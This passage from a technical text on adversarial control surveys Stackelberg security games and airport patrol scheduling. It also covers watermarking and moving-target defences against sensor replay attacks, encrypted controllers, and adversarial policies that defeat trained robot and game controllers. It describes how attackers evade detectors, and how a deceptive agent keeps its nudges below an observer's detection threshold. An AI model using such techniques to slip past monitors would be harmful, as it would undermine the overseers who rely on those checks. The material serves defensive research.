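In a zero-sum game, announcing the best mixed strategy does no harm, as with the guard's 3/4. When the players' interests only partly conflict, announcing a strategy can be better than keeping it secret. Game theorists call a game a Stackelberg game if one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, observes it and picks a best response. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described how a firm can gain by committing to a level of production before its rival chooses.

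Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, give a small example. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose in secret, A is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it plays C and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower prefers D, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between A and B, the follower still prefers D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The follower prefers D as long as the probability of A is below 2/3, so the leader can get almost 3.67 on average by committing to a probability just below that.

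The commitment has to be credible. Once the follower has chosen D, the leader would do better to play A every time, and a follower who expected this would go back to C. A leader who merely promises to use the coin therefore gains nothing. Credible commitment may be easier for a controller than for a person, because outsiders can sometimes inspect the controller's program and check that it is the one running.

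In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) analysed all finite two-player games of this kind. They found that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those in the Nash equilibria of the same game without a leader. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player. The advantage depends on being able to commit to a mixed strategy, since a leader who had to announce a definite move in rock-paper-scissors would always lose.

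Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to study how hard it is to compute the best commitment. With one type of follower, a computer can go through the follower's moves, find the leader's best strategy among those that would lead the follower to choose each move, and keep the best result. If the leader may face several types of follower and cannot tell which, the combinations of moves multiply and the problem is NP-hard, so computing time can grow very quickly with the number of types.

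Announcing a patrol can also deter attacks. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, gives an example in which an attacker gains 30 from an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. If guards are present with probability c, the attacker expects 30 − 40c, which is negative when c is above 3/4. An attacker who knows that c is 80% should therefore stay away, but one who wrongly believes it is 50% will attack. Even if the guards are there, the defender then has to deal with an attack that announcing the true probability would have prevented.

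### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR is a scheduling program based on these ideas. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it on a trial basis in August 2007 to choose which approach roads should have vehicle checkpoints, and in November to assign dog patrols to terminals. They had too few officers to cover everything, and an attacker could watch them for weeks before acting. They had previously alternated checkpoints, so that one active today would be inactive tomorrow. Like the guard's rota, this spread the coverage but let an observer predict it.

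In the program's model, the police are the leader and the followers are several types of adversary, from amateurs to well-financed groups. The payoffs depend on the road an attacker uses, the damage an attack by that road could do, and the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. The game is not zero-sum, because even a caught attacker may gain from the publicity.

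Suppose two checkpoints can be placed on three roads, A, B and C, and an attack by road C would do little damage. Pita and colleagues say a likely result is to cover A and B with 70% probability, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. The program then draws the schedule at random with these probabilities. The largest real problem they describe was scheduling dog patrols, with 784 possible assignments and four types of adversary. Their solver took less than 80 seconds, while an older method could handle only two types within 20 minutes.

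Police officers can override the schedule by requiring or forbidding a checkpoint, because they may have intelligence the model lacks. Frequent overrides would undo the randomisation. In the example, forbidding a checkpoint on road C leaves only one possible schedule, A and B, and anyone who noticed could drive in by road C. The program warns officers when an override conflicts strongly with its probabilities, but still allows the override.

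Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's strategy with one that gave every option the same probability. With one checkpoint and mostly the weaker type of adversary, the police scored −1.72 with ARMOR and −2.11 with equal probabilities. For the dog patrols on a Friday, three teams scored 1.37 with ARMOR, while six teams with equal probabilities scored −1.47. These scores come from the same model that ARMOR optimises, so ARMOR could not have scored lower than equal probabilities with the same resources. If the model is right, though, the dog patrol result shows that choosing the probabilities well can matter more than doubling the number of teams.

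The model's inputs are partly guesswork. The best strategy hardly changed when the researchers varied the share of each of two adversary types between 10% and 90%, so the police need not know these shares precisely. Errors in the payoffs can matter more. If the depot in the two-site game is worth 6 but the guard believes it is worth 3, the guard watches it three nights out of four and loses 1.5 on average. Watching it every night would have limited the loss to 1.

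The evidence from the airport itself is thin. The use of individual checkpoints varied from week to week. In one comparison, a checkpoint was unused in the first week and active about 14% of the time in the second. Officers made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring in weapons by car. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, and officers might have made the same arrests under the old system. The police liked the program, partly because it saved them the work of drawing up schedules.

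Other American agencies adopted the approach. Ordóñez and colleagues describe IRIS, which schedules air marshals on international flights, and PROTECT, which schedules Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston. They explain that these programs do not simply send patrols to the places attackers have chosen most often, because an intelligent attacker who knew that rule could always anticipate the patrols.

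### Attackers who have not watched for long

All these programs assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. Ordóñez and colleagues justify this by saying that criminals can estimate them in the long run. An attacker who has watched for only a few days may get them wrong.

In the guard's game this makes no difference. At p = 3/4, an attack on either site causes an average loss of 0.75, so a mistaken intruder does as much damage on average as a well-informed one. In the game between leader and follower, a mistaken follower can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. Suppose the follower watches ten rounds and uses the share of A's to estimate the probability that the leader plays A. If the true probability is just under 2/3, the follower sees at least seven A's about 56% of the time and wrongly chooses C. The leader's average payoff falls from almost 3.67 to about 2.55.

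The leader can avoid most of this loss by staying further from the follower's tipping point. The leader does best against this follower by playing A with probability 0.36, which gives an average of about 3.30. A leader who wants to gain from an announcement should therefore make it easy to verify, or leave a margin for misunderstanding.

### Keeping the coin private

Every result in favour of randomising depends on the adversary being unable to predict the random choices. But the source of randomness is part of the controller's implementation, so an adversary may be able to study it like any other part.

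Most computers produce "random" numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. An adversary who works out the generator's internal state can predict all of its later output. The adversary can then predict the controller's randomised choices by copying the generator along with the rest of the controller's program.

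People have made money from this weakness. The journalist Brendan Koerner reported in *Wired* in 2017 that a group based in St Petersburg had learned to predict the generators in certain older slot machines. The group sent players to casinos in several countries, and in 2014 a casino in St. Louis noticed that some of its machines were paying out far too much. An American court later sentenced three of the players to two years in prison. Ordinary gamblers had no means of predicting the generators' output, and the machines had presumably worked as intended for years before someone studied them.

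In the two-site game, randomising helps the guard only if the coin toss stays mostly secret. Suppose the guard watches the depot with probability 3/4, and the intruder learns the toss in advance on a fraction f of the nights. On those nights the intruder always attacks the unguarded site, and the average loss is 1.5. On the other nights it is 0.75. The overall average is 0.75 + 0.75f, which exceeds 1, the loss from always guarding the depot, when f is more than 1/3. Above that threshold, the guard does better by always staying at the depot.

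A biased coin does less damage. If the guard watches the depot 70% of the time instead of 75%, an intruder who notices can raise the loss to 0.9. At 80%, the intruder can raise it only to 0.8, so a guard who is unsure the coin is accurate should err towards watching the depot too often.

Designers can use random number generators from cryptography. Nobody knows a practical way to predict their output without the seed, so the seed must be kept secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers can also draw random numbers from physical noise, such as that in an electronic circuit, though the equipment can fail or drift. People fall into patterns when they try to act at random, which is one reason the airport police wanted a program.

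A good random number generator does not help if its results leak before anyone uses them. ARMOR can produce a schedule for several days at once, and its main screen shows up to a week, so an attacker who saw that screen would know the schedule for all the days shown. Drawing each day's schedule as late as possible shortens the time in which it can leak, but is somewhat less convenient for the officers who carry it out.

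### When it pays to be readable

If the other party wants the same thing as the controller, being unpredictable only makes it harder for them to coordinate. Two ships meeting head-on are safe if both turn to starboard or both turn to port, and may collide otherwise. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, they turn in conflicting directions half the time. If one announces its turn, the other can match it.

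Many controllers work alongside people or machines that need to predict them without being told anything. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) trained a simulated aircraft to stay near a point on the ground while making its position easier for an observer to work out. The observer knew the aircraft's control law and began with a rough idea of its position and velocity, but afterwards saw only its steering commands.

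An aircraft trained only for the task flew in a circle around the point. On a perfect circle the steering command is always the same, so the observer can't use it to work out where on the circle the aircraft is. The researchers trained a second control law with an added reward whenever the observer's estimate was accurate. This aircraft flew almost the same circle, slightly off-centre. Over 14,500 simulated flights, the observer's median position error was about a quarter of that with the first control law. With that first law, the observer lost track of the aircraft completely in almost a third of the flights.

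Making the aircraft readable reduced its performance only slightly. At the 80th percentile of flights, its score for staying near the point fell from 80.1 to 79.1. This is encouraging for robots that need to cooperate without a radio link, but it also carries a risk. A partner can use the commands to find the aircraft because the owner has given it the control law, and an enemy who obtained or learned that law could do the same. A designer should therefore train for readability only where friendly observers are common and a hostile one could do little damage.

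## Concealment, change and deception

When hostile observers are more likely than friendly ones, a designer can try to mislead adversaries about how the system works. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that an alarm which only monitors signals can fail against an adversary who knows the system's model and has access to some of its inputs and outputs. They propose that the operator also act on the system, using whatever freedom it allows, to expose tampering.

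### A secret signal in the control

In 2010 the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin so fast that they broke apart. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them to the control room in a loop during the attack, as Satchidanandan and Kumar recount in *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016). In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares this kind of attack to intruders replaying security camera footage.

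In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence that engineers now call physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its control and checks whether the readings respond to it. In the small plant, let y(k) be the reading the controller receives and e(k) a random number that only the controller knows:

u(k) = −g·y(k) + e(k)

After each step, the controller computes the part of the new reading that it did not expect:

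r(k) = y(k+1) − y(k) − u(k)

If the readings are genuine, r(k) equals the disturbance w(k), which is independent of e(k). If they come from a recording, r(k) equals w′ + e′ − e(k), where w′ and e′ are the disturbance and watermark at the time of the recording. The controller multiplies r by e at every step and averages the products. The average stays near zero for genuine readings, but during a replay it settles near the negative of the watermark's variance. Without a watermark, r would equal w′ during a replay, which looks exactly like the ordinary disturbance.

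Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the watermark has variance 0.1. After 100 steps of replay, the average is about −0.1, roughly three times the typical chance variation in normal operation. With a gain of 0.618, the watermark raises the average of x² + u² by 16%, from 1.62 to 1.88, even when there is no attack. Detecting a replay twice as fast requires doubling the watermark's variance, which also doubles this increase.

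*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds the watermark with the best trade-off between detection and control performance while it is still learning how the plant works. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes two ways to reduce the disturbance a watermark causes. One is to use the watermark only periodically. The other is to add it to the sensor readings before transmission and remove it before the controller uses them, so that it never disturbs the plant. This second method requires the sensor to hold the same secret as the controller, so it gives no protection against a corrupt sensor.

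Satchidanandan and Kumar extend watermarking from replays to arbitrary false readings. They prove that, under suitable conditions, corrupt sensors can stay undetected only if the distortion they add has zero average power, even if every sensor is corrupt and they all work together. In the small plant, a corrupt sensor with access to the gain can work out the sum of the disturbance and the watermark from the change in the state, but it cannot separate the two. If it removes part of the disturbance from its readings to make room for distortion, it also removes part of the watermark, which is detectable in the average of r times e. If it adds distortion without removing anything, the mean square of r rises above 1.

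An attack with an average power of zero can still cause serious harm. Suppose the sensor in the water tank raises its reports by an extra 0.01 at each step for 500 steps and then holds the error constant. The reports are now 5 too high, so the controller keeps the tank 5 too low. During the drift, r is off by only 0.01 per step, which is far too little to notice in noise of variance 1. Afterwards r is normal, because the tank has no natural level that would expose a constant error. Checking an independent gauge once a day would catch this more reliably than any watermark.

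Watermarking depends on the adversary not knowing the watermark e(k). It fails against the intruder who listens first and then takes over the loop, because that intruder can read the control signal, which contains the watermark. Once the intruder has a good model of the plant, its simulated readings respond to the watermark as genuine ones would.

An adversary can defeat watermarking even without reading the control signal. Suppose it adds one unit of water to the tank at each step and subtracts the running total from the sensor's reports. After four steps the tank holds four extra units, but nothing in the reports is unusual. They still contain the watermark because the adversary subtracts only the effect of the water it added.

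### Changing the scale of the sensors

The subtraction works because the adversary knows how much a unit of water changes the reading. A moving target defence keeps changing such relationships, so the adversary's knowledge is always out of date. In *Moving Target Defense Approach to Detecting Stuxnet-like Attacks*, by Tian, Tan and colleagues, each sensor multiplies its reading by a secret factor that changes every period. The sensor and the control centre compute the same factors from a shared seed, and the control centre divides by the factor before using the reading.

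Suppose the factor in the water tank was 1 when the adversary learned it and is now 1.5. The tank is 4 too high, so the sensor sends 6. The adversary subtracts 4, and the controller divides the remaining 2 by 1.5, which gives an unexplained error of 1.33.

Tian and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 39 buses (junctions) and 10 generators. The controller kept the voltage steady at ten buses. The attackers knew the model and could alter every control and sensor signal on the network. With factors varying between 0.5 and 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1% per period, the defence caught the subtraction attack about half the time in the first period and almost always by the end of the fourth. A watermark about as strong as the grid's noise caught it at a rate hardly above the false-alarm rate.

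Protecting only some of the sensors also failed. When three of the ten sensors kept a fixed scale and the attackers knew which ones, the detection rate again fell close to the false-alarm rate, because the attackers could confine the damage to the buses those three sensors monitored.

Replays were easier to catch, and factors within about 5% of 1 exposed nearly all of them. A grid's voltages are far from zero, so every reading reflects the current factor. In a plant that holds its state at zero, changing the factor would not reveal a replay, since zero times any factor is zero. The factor also has to change every period. If it stayed the same for two periods, an attacker could replay the first period's reading in the second undetected.

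Because the control centre undoes the scaling, this defence barely affects the control. It requires equipment to change each sensor's scale, and work to keep the seeds secret and synchronised. Noise makes the defence less effective. When the noise doubled, the factors had to vary about twice as much for the defence to catch 80% of subtraction attacks.

An adversary can also learn the defence's parameters. If it knows that the tank was at 10 and the control was −5, it expects a level of about 5. If the sensor then sends 7.5, the adversary can infer that the factor is about 1.5. Frequently changing a parameter is therefore not enough if a single observation reveals its new value. Tian and colleagues describe this attack and suggest several remedies. For example, the operator can also vary the strength of the actuators, so that the adversary cannot predict the level, or add a secret number to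 each reading, which the control centre then subtracts.

Zhang (2023), in *Defense Against Malicious Parameter Identification*, finds the same weakness in other active defences and tests two remedies. The first encodes the readings in a larger number of signals and adds noise that the receiver can remove. The noise can be as large as the designer likes, but an eavesdropper who obtains some of the original readings can break the code. The second updates the watermark's parameters according to the hidden state of an auxiliary system. Zhang argues that an eavesdropper would struggle to reconstruct these parameters because the computation is difficult and the signals reveal too little about the hidden state.

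### Computing on encrypted signals

Ordinary encryption protects a reading on its way to the controller, but the controller has to decrypt the reading to use it. An intruder in the controller's computer can then see the reading and the gain. In 2015 Kiminao Kogiso and Takahiro Fujita proposed a controller that never decrypts anything. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer.

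A toy version of the RSA cipher shows how this works. It encrypts a number by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. It decrypts the result the same way, but raises it to the seventh power instead of cubing it. In this example, the gain is 2 and the reading is 7, ignoring the minus sign.

1. The designer encrypts the gain as 8 and stores it in the controller.
2. The sensor encrypts the reading. The cube of 7 is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13.
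3. The controller multiplies 8 by 13 to get 104, which leaves a remainder of 5, and sends 5 to the plant.
4. The actuator decrypts 5 and gets 14, which is 2 × 7.

An intruder in the controller sees only 8, 13 and 5. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also need a cipher that mixes in fresh randomness, such as ElGamal, because otherwise equal readings would look the same once encrypted. Ciphers like ElGamal only allow encrypted numbers to be multiplied, so the actuator decrypts the separate products and adds them. Other ciphers allow addition, or both operations, but allowing both takes much more computation.

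An adversary who can watch the plant can work out the gain from how the state changes, however good the cipher is. Encryption is therefore most useful when the adversary cannot watch the plant and the controller's owner runs it on a computer they do not fully trust, such as a rented server.

Encryption of this kind does not prevent tampering either. In the toy cipher, anyone can encrypt 2 as 8, because the encryption rule is public. An intruder who multiplies the controller's output of 5 by this 8 gets 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The actuator decrypts 7 as 28, so the intruder has doubled the control without reading it. Doing this at every step would turn a gain of 1.2 into 2.4 and make the small plant unstable. The operator therefore needs a separate way to check that nobody has altered the signals.

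Complicated cryptography can also slow the loop considerably because, as Zhang notes, sensors and actuators often have little computing power. Suppose the delay makes the small plant's controller respond to the previous reading instead of the current one. With a gain of 1, an error of 8 then repeats the cycle 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0 indefinitely. No controller with this delay can correct the two latest pushes in time, so an adversary who pushes directly on the plant can cause an error of at least 2. Without the delay, a gain of 1 would have limited the error to 1.

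These ciphers also work on whole numbers, so the designer has to scale and round every gain and reading. A gain of 0.618 becomes 618 and a reading of 2.35 becomes 235, and the actuator divides the product by 100,000. Scaling is harder for a controller with memory. If the memory fades by half at each step, every multiplication by 0.5 adds a decimal place, and the controller cannot round the result while it is encrypted. After 100 steps the memory would need 100 extra digits. Designers can avoid this by sending the memory to the plant for decryption and rounding, which takes extra messages, or by rewriting the control law so that its memory uses only whole-number coefficients.

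### Teaching the adversary the wrong attack

A defender can supply false information instead of withholding information. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who does not know how the plant works and learns the best attack from recordings of its behavior. While the adversary records, the defender changes how the plant behaves.

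Their simplest example is a plant in continuous time whose error x shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. The adversary adds a push a = K·x, which drives the error away from zero, so the error shrinks at the rate 1 − K. The adversary wants large errors but has to pay for its effort, so it chooses K to maximise the total over time of x² − R·a², where R is the price of effort. Starting from an error of 1, and for K below 1, this total is

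(1 − R·K²) / (2·(1 − K))

At R = 2, the best K is about 0.29, and the error still dies out. At R = 0.5, the total grows without limit as K approaches 1, so the adversary's best plan is to push at least as hard as the plant recovers, which keeps the error from ever dying out.

The defender wants the adversary to choose K = 0.2. During the recording, it adds a control of −4.1x, which makes the error shrink at a rate of 5.1 instead of 1. The adversary now maximises (1 − 0.5K²)/(2·(5.1 − K)) and gets K = 0.2, because pushing hard against such a fast recovery seems a waste of effort. The defender then removes the extra control, and when the adversary attacks the real plant with K = 0.2, the error still shrinks at a rate of 0.8.

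The defender is in effect bluffing, by using a very strong controller only while the adversary is watching. This works whatever learning method the adversary uses, because the recordings accurately show how the plant behaved during that time. For plants with many state variables, Fotiadis and colleagues find the deceptive control with an iterative algorithm and prove that it converges under certain conditions.

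They tested the method on a simulated aircraft with five state variables, in which the adversary controlled two of the seven actuators. The table shows the total squared error during the attack.

| Price of effort, R | Attack learned without deception | Attack learned under deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | unstable | 0.00795 |
| 0.4 | 0.02284 | 0.00792 |
| 0.6 | 0.00823 | 0.00791 |
| 0.8 | 0.00806 | 0.00791 |

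At R = 0.6, deception reduced nine of the attack's ten coefficients to less than 28% of their best values, but it reduced the total error by only 4%, because the best attack did little harm when effort was penalized that heavily. Deception helped most when the penalty was low, cutting the error by about two-thirds at R = 0.4 and preventing the aircraft from becoming unstable at R = 0.2.

The defender has to know the plant and the adversary's objective. Fotiadis and colleagues tested a defender that was wrong about the objective, and the learned attack was still weak, but the defender's mistake was smaller than it looks. They multiplied the weight on errors by 5 and the weight on effort by 3.3. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the best attack, so the defender was wrong by a factor of just 1.5.

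The bluff also fails if the adversary keeps recording. In the simple example, an adversary who attacks with K = 0.2 expects the error to shrink at a rate of 4.9 but sees it shrink at 0.8. The adversary can then learn the real dynamics and try again. The defender gains time, which may be enough if it finds the adversary in the meantime.

*A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (Mukherjee and Adetola, 2021) describes a method for a controller that has to learn the plant from the same recordings as the adversary. While learning, the controller adds a hidden input that depends on the state, through an actuator the adversary cannot reach. In the small plant, a hidden input of 0.3x would make an eavesdropper believe that errors grow by 30% per step without control. The controller knows the hidden input, so it can account for it and still learn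 the right control law.

After the learning ends, the controller turns off the hidden input. Suppose the eavesdropper now pushes by 1 at each step and subtracts its model's predicted effect from each reading. The model predicts effects of 1 and then 2.3, but the true effects are 1 and 2, so the second reading is off by 0.3 and the discrepancy keeps growing. The method needs at least one safe actuator, because an adversary who controls all of them would not be deceived.

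### Limiting what an observer can infer

In *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask how far an agent can mislead an observer that suspects deception. Their simulated agent has a speed and a position, and its task is to follow a planned speed. It can also nudge its position in a fixed pattern. This takes effort and doesn't help with the task, but it spoils the observer's data. The observer knows the agent's dynamics and the pattern, and it sees the agent's whole state. After each step, it compares how well "full pattern" and "no nudging" explain the data, and concludes that the agent is deceiving it if the full pattern is 99 times as likely to have produced them.

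The agent sets the intensity of its deception between 0 (no nudging) and 0.5 (following the pattern exactly). In repeated simulations at 0.04, the chance that the observer had enough evidence of deception was below 2% at each of 20 steps. Kim and colleagues prove only that this chance is below 90% at the same intensity. Higher intensities made the deception stronger but worsened performance on the main task and raised the risk of detection.

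The observer's test makes stealth easier because it compares only "no nudging" with "full pattern". An agent that follows the pattern at less than half strength is closer to "no nudging", so on average the evidence counts against deception. An observer who also tested for weaker versions of the pattern would catch more. Kim and colleagues leave for future work how much the nudges distort what the observer infers, so their results show that the deception can stay hidden but not that it helps the agent much.

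Fotiadis and Topcu (2025), in *Adversarial Observability and Performance Trade-offs in Optimal Control*, protect the state without any false data. They assume that the adversary can measure only part of the state and has to infer the rest from how that part moves. The operator therefore chooses a control law that weakens the connection between the two. In their introductory example, the adversary sees x₁ and wants to know x₂:

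rate of change of x₁ = x₂ + u  
rate of change of x₂ = u

If u = −x₂, the two terms in the first equation cancel, so x₁ reveals nothing about x₂. But x₁ then never returns to zero, so the operator needs a compromise. Under the best ordinary control law, x₂ affects the rate of change of x₁ with a weight of 0.31. When Fotiadis and Topcu allowed a small loss of performance, their algorithm found a law that reduced this weight almost to zero and still brought both variables back to zero.

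They also used the simulated aircraft, with an adversary who could measure three of its five state variables. Their measure of how hard the state is to reconstruct rose from 558 to 31,504, with little loss of performance. The measure is proportional to the square of the error that the adversary cannot avoid because of noise, so that error rose about sevenfold. Almost all of the increase came from one variable that the adversary could not measure directly.

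In another simulation, the aim was to hide a satellite's height relative to an observer that followed it and could measure only the distance between them, to within about 10 metres. Under the ordinary control law, the observer could accurately estimate the height from how the distance changed. Under the new law, the observer's estimates had large errors, even though Fotiadis and Topcu gave it the control law and a full model of the motion.

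The operator has to know which sensors the adversary has, or at least have a list that includes them all. The protection disappears if the adversary gains another sensor, such as a camera that shows the satellite's direction. The model also assumes that the adversary cannot read the control signal.

### Secrets that an operator can renew

Most of these defences fail once the adversary knows enough, so they seem to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle. Their supporters can reply that the principle allows a secret key. Designers can publish how a watermark, a changing sensor scale or an encrypted controller works, as long as the operator keeps the seed or key private and replaces it if it leaks.

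This is a good reply for those three defences, but renewal has limits. The attackers in Tian and colleagues' model can alter everything on the network, so the new seed has to reach the sensors by another route. The operator also has to find out that the old seed has leaked, and an adversary who can produce convincing readings gives no sign of the leak. Someone who had a watermark's seed for a day may also have learned how the plant works, and that knowledge remains useful after the seed is replaced because the plant has not changed.

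The reply is weaker for the bluff on the simulated aircraft, because the secret there is the behaviour of the aircraft itself. An adversary who has read about the method will distrust its first recordings and make more. Once it has learned the true dynamics, the defender cannot replace them. The satellite's control law avoids this problem because it relies on a physical limit to what the observer can measure, not on a secret.

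Even a perfectly kept secret does not limit the harm an adversary can do by disturbing the system directly. An adversary with a hose can push the water level in the tank as far from its mark as the gain allows, with or without a watermark. The operator may detect this sooner because the readings are trustworthy, but only a better gain or a stronger pump reduces the error.

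## Learned controllers: adversarial policies and training against them

A designer can calculate a better gain for the small plant, but nobody can do the same for a robot with a dozen joints walking over rubble, or for a program that plays the board game Go. Engineers instead let a computer find the control law by trial and error. Controllers made this way can beat every ordinary opponent and still lose to an otherwise weak one trained specifically against them.

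### Learning by playing against oneself

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. The policy is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. If the task is a game, the program also needs opponents. In self-play it uses copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

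A program can improve in this way forever without becoming hard to exploit. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always trains against its latest version. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before, but each loses every round to an opponent who knows what it plays. Some idealised forms of self-play avoid this. If each version learns the best response to the average of all earlier versions, that average approaches the saddle point.

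Real training falls short of this ideal. A neural network improves in small steps and learns only from situations in its own games, so it may play badly in situations that its copies never create. There was some reason to hope this would matter less for very strong players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) mention an earlier argument that cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors become rarer in games such as Go as skill increases.

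### An opponent that wins lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this kind in games between simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The new blocker could see what the runner did but not inside its network.

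The ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, and the new one won 86%. The new blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without the blocker touching it. The blocker affected the runner only through what the runner saw, like the attacker that herded robots by posing as an obstacle.

To test that explanation, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing its reported position at a typical starting value.

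| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse in ordinary games but was almost completely protected from the attack. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of their games, so strange behavior alone did not make the runner fall; the adversary had found particular postures that disrupted this particular network.

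The attack worked less well when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo game, where a robot loses as soon as it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of its three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. The adversary also won much less often in a version with four-legged robots, which have fewer joint positions for the other player to see.

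Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But the retrained runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker still beat it 57% of the time. Retraining stopped contorted opponents from confusing the runner, but when the researchers repeated the attack on each retrained runner, the new blockers won at least as often as the original adversary had. They did so by lying flat and tripping the runner instead.

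### Seeing inside the victim's network

Those attackers could not see inside their victims. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) measured how much faster an attacker learns when it can. The experiments used a simulated football game in which each program controls a team of eleven, and trained attackers against 20 different victims. One type of attacker saw only the pitch. Others also saw either the victim's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well it was doing, or the numbers in the last internal layer of its network, or both.

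All the attackers with inside information did better than the one without. Those that saw the internal layer did as well after 5 million training steps as the outside attacker did after 50 million, and they kept improving. In this game, keeping the network secret meant the attacker needed about ten times as much training, but it did not prevent the attack. The victims may have been unusually easy to predict, because Casper and colleagues had trained them to act almost deterministically, so knowing a victim's action probabilities was nearly the same as knowing its next action.

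Casper and colleagues think this mainly helps defenders. A controller's designers can always look inside it, so they can search for weaknesses faster than an outsider. They lose that advantage if they publish the network or someone steals it.

### Toppling a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for small disturbances that would make a four-legged robot fall. They first tested a simple controller against an adversary that could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons (about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag) in each horizontal direction. Four standard tests, which use random pushes of the same strength, never toppled the robot in 1,000 trials. The trained adversary toppled it every time by adjusting each push to the robot's current movement.

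People found the weakness hard to exploit. The researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simulated robot with joysticks for five minutes each, and only three made it fall. The quickest of them needed 4 seconds on average, while an adversary limited to similar information and reaction speed needed 1.4.

The second controller was much stronger. A team had used it in a competition for robots working underground, run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, and it rarely failed in the field. The adversary could alter the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading, and push on the robot's feet with up to 15 newtons. In simulation, no single one of these toppled the robot, but any two together did. Combining altered commands with false angles also made the real robot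 lose its balance on flat ground. When the angle errors were limited to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality.

Errors this large can occur without an attacker. The robot's own estimates were sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees while it walked on a flat indoor floor. But ordinary errors do not follow the sequence the adversary chose, which may explain why the controller so rarely failed in use.

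Shi and colleagues retrained the strong controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. A new adversary then failed to topple it, even with angle errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the old controller had quickly lost it. Retraining barely affected ordinary walking, changing the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 metres per second.

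This is a better result than Gleave and colleagues obtained, but it depends on how good the second search was. Each run of the method tends to settle on one way of attacking, so a failed run leaves other ways untried, and the controller may still be vulnerable to them. In one experiment with the simple controller, the researchers allowed the first adversary to push sideways in only one direction, then retrained the controller on those pushes. A new adversary that could push both ways toppled it again, mostly by pushing in the direction missing from the retraining.

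Controllers that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. In simulation, the same method toppled a robot whose controller computes its movements from an explicit model of the robot's physics.

### Training a controller and its adversary together

In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues proposed training a controller alongside an adversary from the start, a method they called robust adversarial reinforcement learning. The adversary pushes the controlled system while the controller learns to cope. A common arrangement is for the two to take turns, with one learning while the other stays fixed. If J is the cost to the controller, the goal is to find

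min over controllers, max over adversaries, of J(controller, adversary)

This has the same form as the game behind H-infinity control. For linear plants, engineers can solve that game exactly, so its guarantee covers every disturbance. Here both players are neural networks that learn by trial and error, and the "max" is only the best attack that one adversary has found so far. It follows that

J(controller, trained adversary) ≤ J(controller, best response)

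The designer can measure how much damage the trained adversary does, but safety depends on the most damage any adversary could do. If the trained adversary does little damage, the controller may be safe, or the adversary may have learned badly.

Suppose the small plant's controller has a gain of 0.5, pushes are no larger than 1, and an adversary has learned to push steadily in one direction. Retraining the controller against that adversary alone raises the gain towards 2, because the error under a steady push is 1 divided by the gain. Suppose training stops when the gain reaches 1.9.

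| Controller | Gain | Error, steady push | Error, alternating push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Retrained on the steady push | 1.9 | 0.53 | 10 |
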